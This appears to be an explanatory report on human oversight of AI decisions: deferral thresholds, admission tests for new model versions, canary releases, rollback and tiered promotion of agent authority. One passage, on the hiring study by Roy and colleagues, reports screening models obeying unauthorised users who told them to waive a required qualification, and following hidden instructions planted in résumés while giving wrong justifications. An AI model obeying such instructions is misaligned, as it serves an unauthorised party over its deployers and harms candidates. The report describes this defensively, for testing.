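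The weekly sample of 500 payments is small for measuring the error rate just above the threshold. If 5% of payments score in that range, the sample will contain about 25 of them. An error rate of 6.5% would mean an average of 1.6 mistakes among those 25, and twice that rate would mean 3.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retailer should check extra payments near the threshold and keep the random sample for checking the contract's overall limit of 1%.

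A model update can change which cases a rule sends to a person, even when the new version looks better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. An instruction to send every 10 to a second reader would therefore send more of these cancers after the update.

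### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, even with the clerks' error rate added, treats clerks as equally good at every request. Suppose the model is 90% confident about two requests, and letting it decide has an expected cost of €20 for each. One request includes a handwritten note. Clerks misread such notes only 1% of the time, so a review has an expected cost of €7. The other includes a digitally altered photograph, which fools clerks 20% of the time, so a review has an expected cost of €45. A single confidence threshold sends both requests to a clerk, although the model should decide the second.

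"Learning to defer" trains a model to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models together with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, so that each model learned when the decision-maker was likely to do better. Overall accuracy or fairness improved even with flawed decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training objective that, when minimised, provably leads to the best possible division of cases, given enough data and a flexible enough model. A model trained this way can also specialise, devoting less of its capacity to cases that the expert handles well.

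This approach requires the retailer to collect requests for which it knows both the clerk's decision and the right answer, including requests that the model would normally handle itself. It has to collect this data again as clerks leave or improve. Specialisation also has a drawback when the clerks are overloaded, because the model may be worst at the requests it learned to leave to them.

Even without any training, the retailer can measure how often clerks make mistakes on the requests they receive. Their 4% error rate may be an average over easy and hard requests. If they get 15% of the doubtful requests wrong, a review costs €35 and the threshold should be 82.5%.

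### When a fact is missing

A confidence score combines all of the model's uncertainty into one number, so a clerk who receives a request marked 88% confident must first find out what is uncertain. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose that the system hand a case to a person when "a decision-critical value cannot be resolved reliably", a rule that identifies what is in doubt.

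The rule is part of a method called O-I-B-A-R, after its steps OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Staff start with a judgement that could fail (OPEN), such as that an agent should show sympathy to customers who dispute a price or refund before it discusses a solution. They then record when this works (IS), such as when a customer is upset and has not said what they want. Next they describe a case in which it failed (BUT), such as a customer who kept asking for the refund amount and became more frustrated with each expression of sympathy.

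Comparing the two cases shows that the original rule left out whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a figure. Li and Zhao call a fact a "suspension" when staff know it is relevant but its value in the present case is unknown. After the system acts (ACTION), the outcome (RESULT) may confirm the rule, move a limit or reveal another relevant fact. For example, if the customer rejects the amount because similar customers got more, staff may need to add fairness to the list of relevant facts.

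When the system suspends a decision, it first looks up the missing fact or asks the customer, and it refers the case to a person only if it requires judgement. "Escalate complex cases" becomes "escalate when the customer's need is unclear", so the clerk knows what to decide. The method also separates known exceptions, which require a different action, from unknowns, which require a question. A rule that records only whether its usual condition holds would treat both alike.

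The retailer still has to put a number on "reliably", and it has to go back to costs to do so. Asking for a photograph of a damaged shoe is worthwhile only if the photograph could change the decision and a mistake would cost more than the delay. Staff can use O-I-B-A-R to help them work out what to ask, and Chow's rule to decide when the answer is worth waiting for.

No list of relevant facts is certain to be complete, but Li and Zhao show how to limit the chance that a case will reveal a missing one. If *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new, the chance that the next case does is at most about 3/*T*, with 95% confidence. After 300 such cases the limit is 1%, which at the refund desk would still allow 100 cases a day that reveal a missing fact. The formula assumes that cases are independent, that their mix stays the same and that staff report failures. Li and Zhao point out that people may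 stop reporting failures if the records name them, and the list will then seem complete because nobody is adding to it.

Nobody has yet shown that the method improves real work. Li and Zhao hypothesise that it would reduce both missed and unnecessary handovers. They accept that the case for the method would weaken if independent analysts could not agree on which facts matter.

### Deciding about a whole role

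Some harms of automation build up over many requests. Clerks lose nothing when the model handles one routine refund, but after two years there may be nobody left who could run the desk by hand. Chow's rule, applied one request at a time, would not account for that loss.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a protocol that scores a role before the organisation commits to automating it. A role goes through five gates in order and stops at the first one it fails. The three researchers work at Santander AI Lab, part of the banking group.

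| Gate | What it measures | Condition for passing | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit, by default the cost saving | At least 15% | Preserve |
| 2 | Loss of tacit knowledge | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 3 | Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Preserve |
| 4 | Regulatory exposure | Below 0.70 | Hybrid |
| 5 | Loss of trust and social capital | Below 0.70 | Augment |
| Final check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | Hybrid |

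Under "preserve", a person keeps the role. Under "hybrid", the AI system does the work and a person supervises. Under "augment", the system assists and a person decides. A role that meets every criterion is automated.

Each risk score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of three parts. For regulatory exposure, the consequences of the decision count for 40%, the legal situation for 40%, and the cost of bringing back human oversight for 20%. A British loan-approval role scores 1.00, 0.91 and 0.40 on these parts, which gives 0.85 and a hybrid result. The final check uses the average of the risk scores to catch roles with several moderate risks. For example, a role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every individual gate but fails this check.

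The scores come from a form with 40 fields. Six describe the task, 29 feed the gates and five hold comments that do not affect the result. The fields cover, for example, how many years of experience the role requires, how long the organisation could tolerate an outage and whether customers expect a human. Fixed formulas produce the decision, so identical answers always give the same result. A language model may split a process into tasks beforehand and write up the reasons afterwards, but it takes no part in the scoring. Several fields require a rating from 1 to 5, and nobody has measured how well assessors agree, so two people might fill in the form differently for the same task.

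Rodríguez Arias and colleagues illustrate the protocol with four stylised roles, each with a cost saving of 50%, so an organisation that compared only costs would automate all four. Under the protocol, only invoice entry passes every gate. Incident triage fails on resilience, with a score of 0.82, because it has no manual fallback and five other systems depend on it. Coaching for managers fails on trust, and senior architects' design reviews fail on tacit knowledge.

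One part of the resilience formula seems to work backwards. The protocol's rationale is that people provide a safeguard in novel situations, where automated systems tend to fail together. But a role that currently detects novel threats gets a lower risk score, which makes it easier to automate. This factor alone changes the resilience score by about 0.17, more than the 0.12 by which incident triage exceeded its limit.

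The protocol also issues a warning for a whole process when automated tasks make up at least 80% of its working time, unless a regulator requires a human somewhere in the process. That exception is doubtful, because a legally required reviewer may be unable to run the other steps by hand, and because it doesn't cover voluntary checkpoints, even those with well-practised staff.

The weights and thresholds reflect a consensus within the lab, not official Santander Group policy. Pilots in five jurisdictions and a comparison with past automation decisions are under way, but there are no validation results yet.

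### A field test in breast cancer screening

The large, randomised Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a switch point in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each examination. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. It determined how many radiologists read each examination, but radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

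*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, most of the cancers found by screening were among the few examinations with the top score.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
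| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

At scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found. Even if second readers had found the same number of additional cancers, each additional cancer would have required another 5,000 readings. At a score of 10, there was one cancer for every 14 examinations.

In the trial, examinations that the software failed to score went through standard double reading, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers could have halted the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

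Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, analysed all 105,915 women. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other. They found 338 cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were nearly equal, at 772 and 765. The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the scores. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of the women the software had flagged.

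The number of interval cancers is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because some of those found would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial's criterion was that AI support should not lead to over 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support met the criterion.

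Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI support against 93 without it. The count is correct, but the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was not large enough to show superiority on this measure. The evidence on sensitivity is clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University.

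The trial cannot separate the effect of the switch point from the effect of the software's other help. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and marks, which may explain more of the extra cancers found than the split between one and two readers does. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting them to be more alert with high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms with the rest. They also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time.

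The trial also did not test letting the software clear women by itself, since a radiologist read every examination. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates the effect from 99,489 past Norwegian examinations. Letting the software clear examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have cut the number to be read by 55.4% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. Letting it clear scores of 1 to 7 would have cut the number by 70.8% and missed 21 of those cancers. These figures are calculated from old records, and no radiologist worked under such a rule.

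Even within breast screening, the results depend on how the AI is used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares MASAI with two other studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme with one reader per examination, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. The review calculates an average for the three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. MASAI used a single reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

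A refund desk differs in more important ways. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually revealed most of the errors in MASAI, whereas a customer who receives a refund by mistake has little reason to report it. Customers can also learn which wording gets a request paid without review and start using it, so a score that separated good requests from bad ones in spring may no longer do so by autumn.

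## What must a system show before it is admitted to use?

Under clause 11 of the sample contract, the refund model loses its authority to pay refunds as soon as the vendor changes it. If the vendor replaces version 6 with version 7, clerks have to approve every refund themselves, so somebody will soon want version 7 approved quickly. Before version 7 can pay refunds, it usually has to go through registration, offline tests, independent validation, a shadow run, a canary release and formal approval. The retailer should also have tested how it would return to version 6.

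Organisations have used admission tests for years. *The ML Test Score* (2017), a checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, lists 28 tests for machine learning systems, including a canary release and a quick rollback. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of its totals for data, model, infrastructure and monitoring, so a team with an excellent model but no monitoring scores zero. The checklist covers whether a team runs its tests but not how well the system must do in them, which is harder to decide.

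### Registration

A model registry is a catalogue that records, for each version of a model, who built it, the data and code behind it, its test results, and its status (candidate, in service or retired). In many registries the "in service" label also controls which version runs. The refund software loads the version with that label, so staff put version 7 into service by moving the label from version 6, and roll back by returning it to version 6.

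When the model comes from a vendor, the registry entry should cover the whole configuration, not just the model, because the same language model can behave differently with new instructions, another threshold or access to another database. The retailer should also request a fixed version from the vendor by name. If its software requests the latest version, the registry may list version 6 while the desk is already running version 7.

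### How many test cases?

In an offline test, the candidate handles past requests for which the retailer knows the right answers. This cannot harm customers, but the result is only an estimate. Renggli and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how many cases such a test needs. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically testing every change to a program before accepting it.

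Suppose the retailer wants to be 99.99% confident that the model's true accuracy is no more than one percentage point below its accuracy in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a sufficient number of cases:

*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the tolerance, 0.01, and *δ* is the permitted chance of being wrong, 0.0001, which gives about 46,000 test cases. If the model gets 98% of them right, the retailer can conclude that it would get at least 97% right on all requests of the same kind. The test is one-sided, so it guards only against overestimating the model's accuracy.

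Test cases are expensive, so the retailer will want to reuse them for the next candidate. Suppose it has 32 candidates and fixes the list before testing any. Each candidate could pass by luck, so the retailer divides the permitted risk by 32. This replaces ln(1/*δ*) in the formula with ln(32/*δ*) and raises the number of cases to about 63,000.

Usually, though, developers learn whether one candidate passed and then build the next. The second candidate may be one of two, depending on the first result, and the third may be one of four. Over 32 rounds there are more than four billion possible candidates. Nobody knows beforehand which ones the developers will submit, so the test set has to be large enough for them all. The formula now has ln(2³²/*δ*), which gives about 157,000 cases. Each extra round adds about 3,500 cases at this tolerance, even though the developers learn only "pass" or "fail".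 The formula no longer applies if they see the exact score, because that tells them more.

The same formula gives these numbers for weaker demands:

| Confidence and tolerance | One candidate | 32 fixed in advance | 32 in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99%, 1 point | 46,100 | 63,400 | 157,000 |
| 99%, 1 point | 23,000 | 40,400 | 133,900 |
| 99.99%, 5 points | 1,840 | 2,540 | 6,280 |
| 99%, 5 points | 920 | 1,610 | 5,360 |

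The number of test cases needed depends far more on the tolerance than on the accepted risk of error. Accepting a hundred times the risk only halves the number for a single candidate, while a tolerance five times as wide divides it by 25. The retailer can also reduce the number by controlling what the developers learn. The middle column applies if the retailer withholds all results until the end. It also applies if the retailer reports each failure but replaces the test set after the first pass, because until then the developers can have heard only "fail" and so can have taken only one path.

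Checking 46,000 cases at 8 minutes each would take a clerk nearly 900 working days. The refund desk can check fewer, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model of any accuracy and so gives a larger sample than necessary when errors are rare. The contract allows at most 1% of payments to be wrong. The retailer could check 2,000 payments that version 7 would have made and admit that version if no more than 12 are wrong. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. The retailer would have to check more payments to reject fewer models as good as the second.

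A larger sample doesn't correct wrong answers in the test set. In the earlier example, clerks got 4% of reviewed requests wrong. If one clerk supplies each "right answer", the retailer can't use those answers to establish an error rate of 1%. It needs two clerks to judge each case separately and a supervisor to settle their disagreements. A larger sample also doesn't help if all the cases come from the spring and the retailer will start using the model after Christmas.

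### The new version against the old one

If the retailer cares less about version 7's exact accuracy than about whether it beats version 6, it can run both on the same requests and score each request +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If the two versions give different answers to at most 10% of requests, at least 90% of the scores are 0. The scores then vary little, so a smaller sample is enough to estimate their average. For a tolerance of one percentage point at 99.99% confidence, Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing 32 candidates takes about 29,000 cases if the candidates are fixed in advance and 67,000 if they come in succession.

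Clerks don't need to label most of those cases. When both versions give the same answer, the difference between them is zero whatever the right answer is, so clerks have to judge only the disagreements. For a single comparison, the retailer would need about 2,188 labelled cases, or 42 days of a clerk's time, with no allowance for repeated tests. If it tests 32 candidates in succession, each needs 67,000 cases, of which a tenth, or 6,700, must be labelled, though some labels can be reused. The retailer should count the disagreements before any labelling starts, because the saving shrinks if the versions differ on 30% of requests.

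In *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning* (2020), Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues set out to put this theory into practice with a system that fits into existing development tools. They say it was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind.

Comparing each candidate only with the previous version can let small losses add up. Suppose the retailer accepts any candidate that is at most one point worse than the model in service, perhaps because it is cheaper. After ten updates the desk could have lost ten points without failing a test. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for medical AI that learns after release, avoids this by comparing every version with a fixed reference and a minimum level of performance. The possible decisions are approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In a trial with a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the sixth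 version received conditional approval because data had drifted between sites. The seventh went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below the fixed reference. The trial produced all four decisions, which is evidence that the rules can separate such cases, but not that patients do better under them.

### The form of the question matters too

A test of the model may be a poor guide to how the system will perform if the people using it will ask the question differently. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this in hiring. They took 14 job descriptions from fields such as software, law and medicine, and used GPT-5.6 to write a résumé for each that contained every required qualification. From each résumé they made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four open-weight models each judged all 210 résumés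 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

The models judged résumés in several formats, including a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a grade from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which the average judgement fell when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

| Model | Shortlist, yes or no | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
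| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Nemotron gave the weaker candidate a lower score for all 14 jobs but became less likely to shortlist that candidate for only two. For the backend software engineer job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version of the résumé every time. An employer that planned to use MiniMax's yes-or-no answers but tested only its scores would have missed this.

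A cut-off score that suits one model may not suit another. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for the other two models. An employer that keeps a cut-off of 60 when it changes models may pass a quite different group of candidates.

When comparing two résumés directly, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first. An admission test for a system that compares candidates this way has to present every pair in both orders.

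Names had no statistically significant effect overall in the experiment with Indian surnames. The main text reports little or no name bias in any model, but an appendix on names common in the United States lists 29 significant differences between groups, all from Nemotron. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

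The experiment also tested what happened when a user without authority to make exceptions told the system to ignore a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied about 65% of the time. Explicit permissions cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text so that the model could distinguish it from the system's instructions cut it to about 1%. Three of the four models still obeyed every authorised request. A test needs to include both authorised and unauthorised requests, because a system that refuses all exceptions would look perfectly secure if tested only on unauthorised ones.

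Job candidates can attack a screening model by hiding instructions in a résumé. Protective formatting could reduce compliance with these instructions from about 96% to below 6%, but it did not work equally well for every model. GPT-OSS needed only a warning to treat the résumé as evidence, while Nemotron kept following hidden instructions even with a warning and marked text. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the model's stated justification was also wrong. A recruiter who read only the justification could easily have missed the attack.

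The résumés were synthetic, and the experts who checked a sample agreed with the intended ranking in only about 80% of their judgements. The experiment did not cover how recruiters use the results or how well the people hired perform. It gives good evidence that the interface and the decision rule need testing, but only weak evidence about which ones an employer should choose.

### Independent validation, and the guidance for US banks

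Developers tend to test for the failures they have thought of, so the next gate is independent validation. US bank supervisors describe it in some detail in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on 17 April 2026. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

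A central idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the fault corrected. At the refund desk, a junior analyst who reports to the head of the machine learning team might have the expertise but would lack the independence and standing. The guidance gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation chart.

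The reviewers examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. They generally validate a model before its first use. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model sooner, but it should attend more closely to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The refund desk could apply this exception by letting version 7 pay refunds of up to €20 while clerks recheck a larger sample. The desk should also set an end date, which the guidance does not mention, because an emergency arrangement that works well enough can easily become permanent.

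Banks should also name the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and watch for conflicts of interest between developers and validators. Internal audit checks whether the process works, generally without repeating the validation. Most banks keep an inventory of their models, which serves the same purpose as a registry but focuses on risk, including the risk that several models share a faulty assumption. A bank that buys a model may never see its code or data, but should still have it validated and track its results.

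The Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that non-compliance with this guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act when a bank manages model risk so poorly that it breaks the law or follows unsafe or unsound practices as a result.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. If a bank ran the refund desk, the guidance would cover a statistical model that estimates probabilities from order records, but not an agent that uses a language model. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management practices for the agent.

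The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, said the agencies would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

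The OCC has since acted on its own, issuing a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), controls may need to be stricter when a mistake would do more damage or the system has more autonomy. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four risk tiers, and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative fall in the second.

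Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes how validating a system once may be insufficient when its outputs vary or a vendor can change its behaviour. For admission, this is the most important point in the OCC's framework. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A US bank that wants to admit an AI agent therefore has a fair idea of what an OCC examiner may ask, but the framework does not set a standard that the agent must meet.

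### The shadow run, and a hospital's checkpoints

The shadow run follows validation and can expose faults that tests on past records miss. For example, the delivery record for an old request is now complete, but it may have been blank when the customer wrote. A model can do very well on old records by relying on entries that nobody had made when the decision was due.

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, approves algorithms that support clinical decisions through a four-phase process with checkpoints, called ABCDS Oversight. According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, developers first evaluate the model on past patients. The model then runs on new cases as they come in, a phase called "silent evaluation". The later phases cover the model's effectiveness and its general deployment.

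*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* treats the checkpoints in Duke's process as points where a project must stop. It reports that the process governed 52 models when Bedoya and colleagues published their account of it, so a hospital system can run such a process on a fair scale. We can't tell from that number how many bad models the checkpoints stopped or whether patients were safer. A comparison with hospitals that lack such checkpoints would be more informative.

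SR 26-2 describes the qualities reviewers should have but largely leaves the order and timing of their work to the bank, with no set trial on live cases, whereas Duke fixes the sequence. People make the final judgement in both, and *AEGIS* contrasts Duke's committee with its own automatic thresholds. Unlike a threshold, a committee can notice that a test omitted an important group of patients. But a committee that meets every month will struggle to keep up with a vendor that updates its model every week, so a retailer might use thresholds to reject bad versions automatically and leave the rest for people to review.

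A shadow run works better for a model that gives one answer per case than for an agent that takes several steps. If version 7 decides to ask a customer for a photograph, nobody sends the message, so no photograph arrives and the run can't show what the agent would have done next. The retailer can simulate the reply, but then it is also testing the simulation. A shadow run also leaves out people's reactions. Clerks who never see version 7's recommendations can't start to rely on them, and customers can't learn to get round the system.

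### The canary release

Suppose that in its canary release version 7 makes 100 payments a day, chosen at random from those version 6 would otherwise have handled, and clerks check them all. They will find an average of seven mistakes a week if 1% of the payments are wrong, and 14 if 2% are. A rule that stops the release at 12 or more mistakes in a week would stop a model with an acceptable 1% error rate about 5% of the time, and a model with a 2% error rate only about 74% of the time. If the test ran for two weeks with a limit of 21 mistakes, the rule would stop the model with the 2% error rate more than 90% of the time.

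These percentages apply only if the retailer fixes the duration and the limit before it starts. Even a well-run canary will probably miss rare events such as a postal strike, so the daily payment cap has to stay in place after the release is complete.

The speed of feedback also matters, because a canary release that ends before the slowest important result arrives has tested only the faster ones. Clerks can check a refund within hours, but a disputed card payment may take weeks to surface.

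### Approval and a rollback that works

Somebody then has to approve version 7. The approver should see the results of every gate, including failed attempts, since a version that passed on its 32nd try is less convincing than one that passed on its first. The approval should name the exact configuration and the permitted use. Canada's federal government requires more senior approval for automated decisions with greater impact. AI laboratories apply thresholds before they release a model, but a model that meets them may still judge refunds poorly.

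The approver should also ask for proof that staff have carried out a rollback. Switching the registry label back to version 6 takes seconds, but that version may be unable to read the order records if engineers changed their format for version 7. Staff also have to restore the old threshold along with the old model. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse when it tried to undo a faulty software release during a crisis. By rehearsing at a quiet time, the retailer would learn how long a rollback takes and which requests get stuck halfway.

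Rolling back the software does not recover money it has already paid out by mistake. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions procedures for reversing harmful actions and for suspending a system. At the refund desk, staff would need a list of every payment version 7 made, a way to find the wrong ones, and a decision on which are worth recovering. They would also have to find customers whose requests the system had wrongly delayed.

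The vendor may have switched off version 6, which would leave the clerks as the only fallback. At 8 minutes per request, 10,000 requests a day would take 191 clerks, and the desk has 23. Before admitting any version, the retailer therefore has to decide which refunds it could pay by a simple fixed rule, which could wait, and how many days' delay its customers would accept and the law would allow.

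## When is a system given more authority, and when does it lose it?

Suppose version 7 passes its tests and pays refunds of up to €100 for three months with few mistakes. The head of refunds wants to promote it by letting it pay up to €500 without prior review. Lowering the confidence threshold or letting the model refuse requests would also be a promotion, even if the refunds staff didn't call it one.

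A system should be given more authority over one kind of task at a time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictitious team that uses coding agents to build payment software. The agents install routine updates to third-party code on their own. They also build ordinary features, but they must ask when the specification is ambiguous and submit evidence for review at the end. For any change to the login system, a person approves the plan first and then reviews each step. The team records these levels in a versioned document and revises them with experience, one class of task at a time, so a good record on routine updates does not give the agents more freedom with the login system.

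### Four sets of rules

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an agent a separate status for each skill. It starts by observing a professional and produces nothing. It then writes drafts in a sandbox, later proposes outputs that a person must approve before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The first move requires only a person's authorisation. For later moves, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's work into windows of *N* consecutive outputs and calculate *ρ*, the share of outputs in a window that a person corrected. The agent moves up if it meets all of these conditions:

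- *ρ* is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- *ρ* is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs reach a quality threshold, if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer.
- A person has authorised the step, and the system has recorded this.

An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails the first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. Meeting it also proves little. If each window has 50 outputs and the true correction rate stays at 4%, the later window will have fewer corrections about 40% of the time by chance. The fixed limit is the more useful test if the windows are large enough.

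*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes four tiers of authority for teams that plan their work in short cycles. At the first tier, the system assists a person. At the second, a person reviews all of its work, at the third a person checks a sample afterwards, and at the fourth the system works independently within set bounds. Before promotion, a system must spend at least three cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, reaching the fourth tier takes at least 32 weeks. The system must also keep its error rate below a limit and make no critical errors, and somebody must confirm that the team has the capacity for the checks required at the next tier.

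Bara also limits how much authority a system can gain from a good record. Even for a well-defined, easily checked task with a mature record, the default is the fourth tier only if errors have minor consequences, the third if the consequences are moderate, and the second if they are severe. If the retailer classed a wrong €500 refund as a severe financial error, clerks would keep reviewing every such refund however well the model performed.

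*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a cloud provider's network. At level 0 they only advise, at level 1 they act with prior approval, and at level 2 people review their actions afterwards. At level 3 they handle approved categories of incident on their own, and at level 4 they can also refine their own procedures. To move up, they must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: correct resolutions, speed, unnecessary or wrong actions, automatic rollbacks and human overrides.

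Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, has no fixed levels. The person or organisation delegating the work sets a ceiling, and the agent's current authority is a set of limits below it, for example on actions, sums and approvals. If *Q*(*A*) is the set of requests that the limits *A* allow, a promotion test applies whenever

*Q*(*A*new) \ *Q*(*A*old) ≠ ∅,

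which means that the new limits would allow at least one consequential request that the old ones did not. Passing the test is necessary for the change but does not guarantee it, because other rules may still forbid it.

This test identifies promotions that look like compromises. Suppose the retailer lowers the payment limit from €100 to €80 but lets the model pay to a card other than the one used for the purchase. The new terms may seem stricter overall, but they allow a €50 payment to a stranger's card, which the old terms did not.

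| Proposal | Scope of a step | Evidence for promotion | Who authorises it | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Low and falling correction rate, plus quality scores where available | A person, on record | Too many corrections, or inputs too unlike earlier ones |
| Bara | One type of task | 3, 5, then 8 cycles, with few errors and no critical ones | The team, at its end-of-cycle review | One critical error, two cycles over the limit, or too little capacity for checks |
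| Malik | One category of incident | Five measures above thresholds | The system, automatically | Too many failures in one category or overall; frequent overrides prompt a review |
| Shajari | Any limit on authority | Evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions | The delegating party's policy, which may require human approval | Evidence that no longer applies, or a change in conditions or policy |

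### Results so far

Of these proposals, only Malik's comes with results from real use. The agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. Malik works on Microsoft's Azure network and reports these figures himself. He doesn't give the thresholds, the number of incidents or a history of promotions and demotions. The results suggest that agents can do this work within limits, but we can't tell whether the ladder promoted them at the right time. The system also restricts how many devices an action can affect and keeps actions reversible, which may explain the safety record better than the promotion rules.

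Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which one language model scored another's answers to 40 to 60 prompts per arm. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered after a change of technique. The pilot did not test giving the system more authority.

Shajari tested demotion and recovery in simulated trading. When the market entered conditions that earlier evaluations had not covered, the agent could only propose trades, and its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It regained its authority when the market returned to conditions the evaluations had covered. Shajari did not test a gradual rise from a low starting point. Neither Bara nor Díaz and colleagues report field results, and Bara describes the numbers of cycles as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

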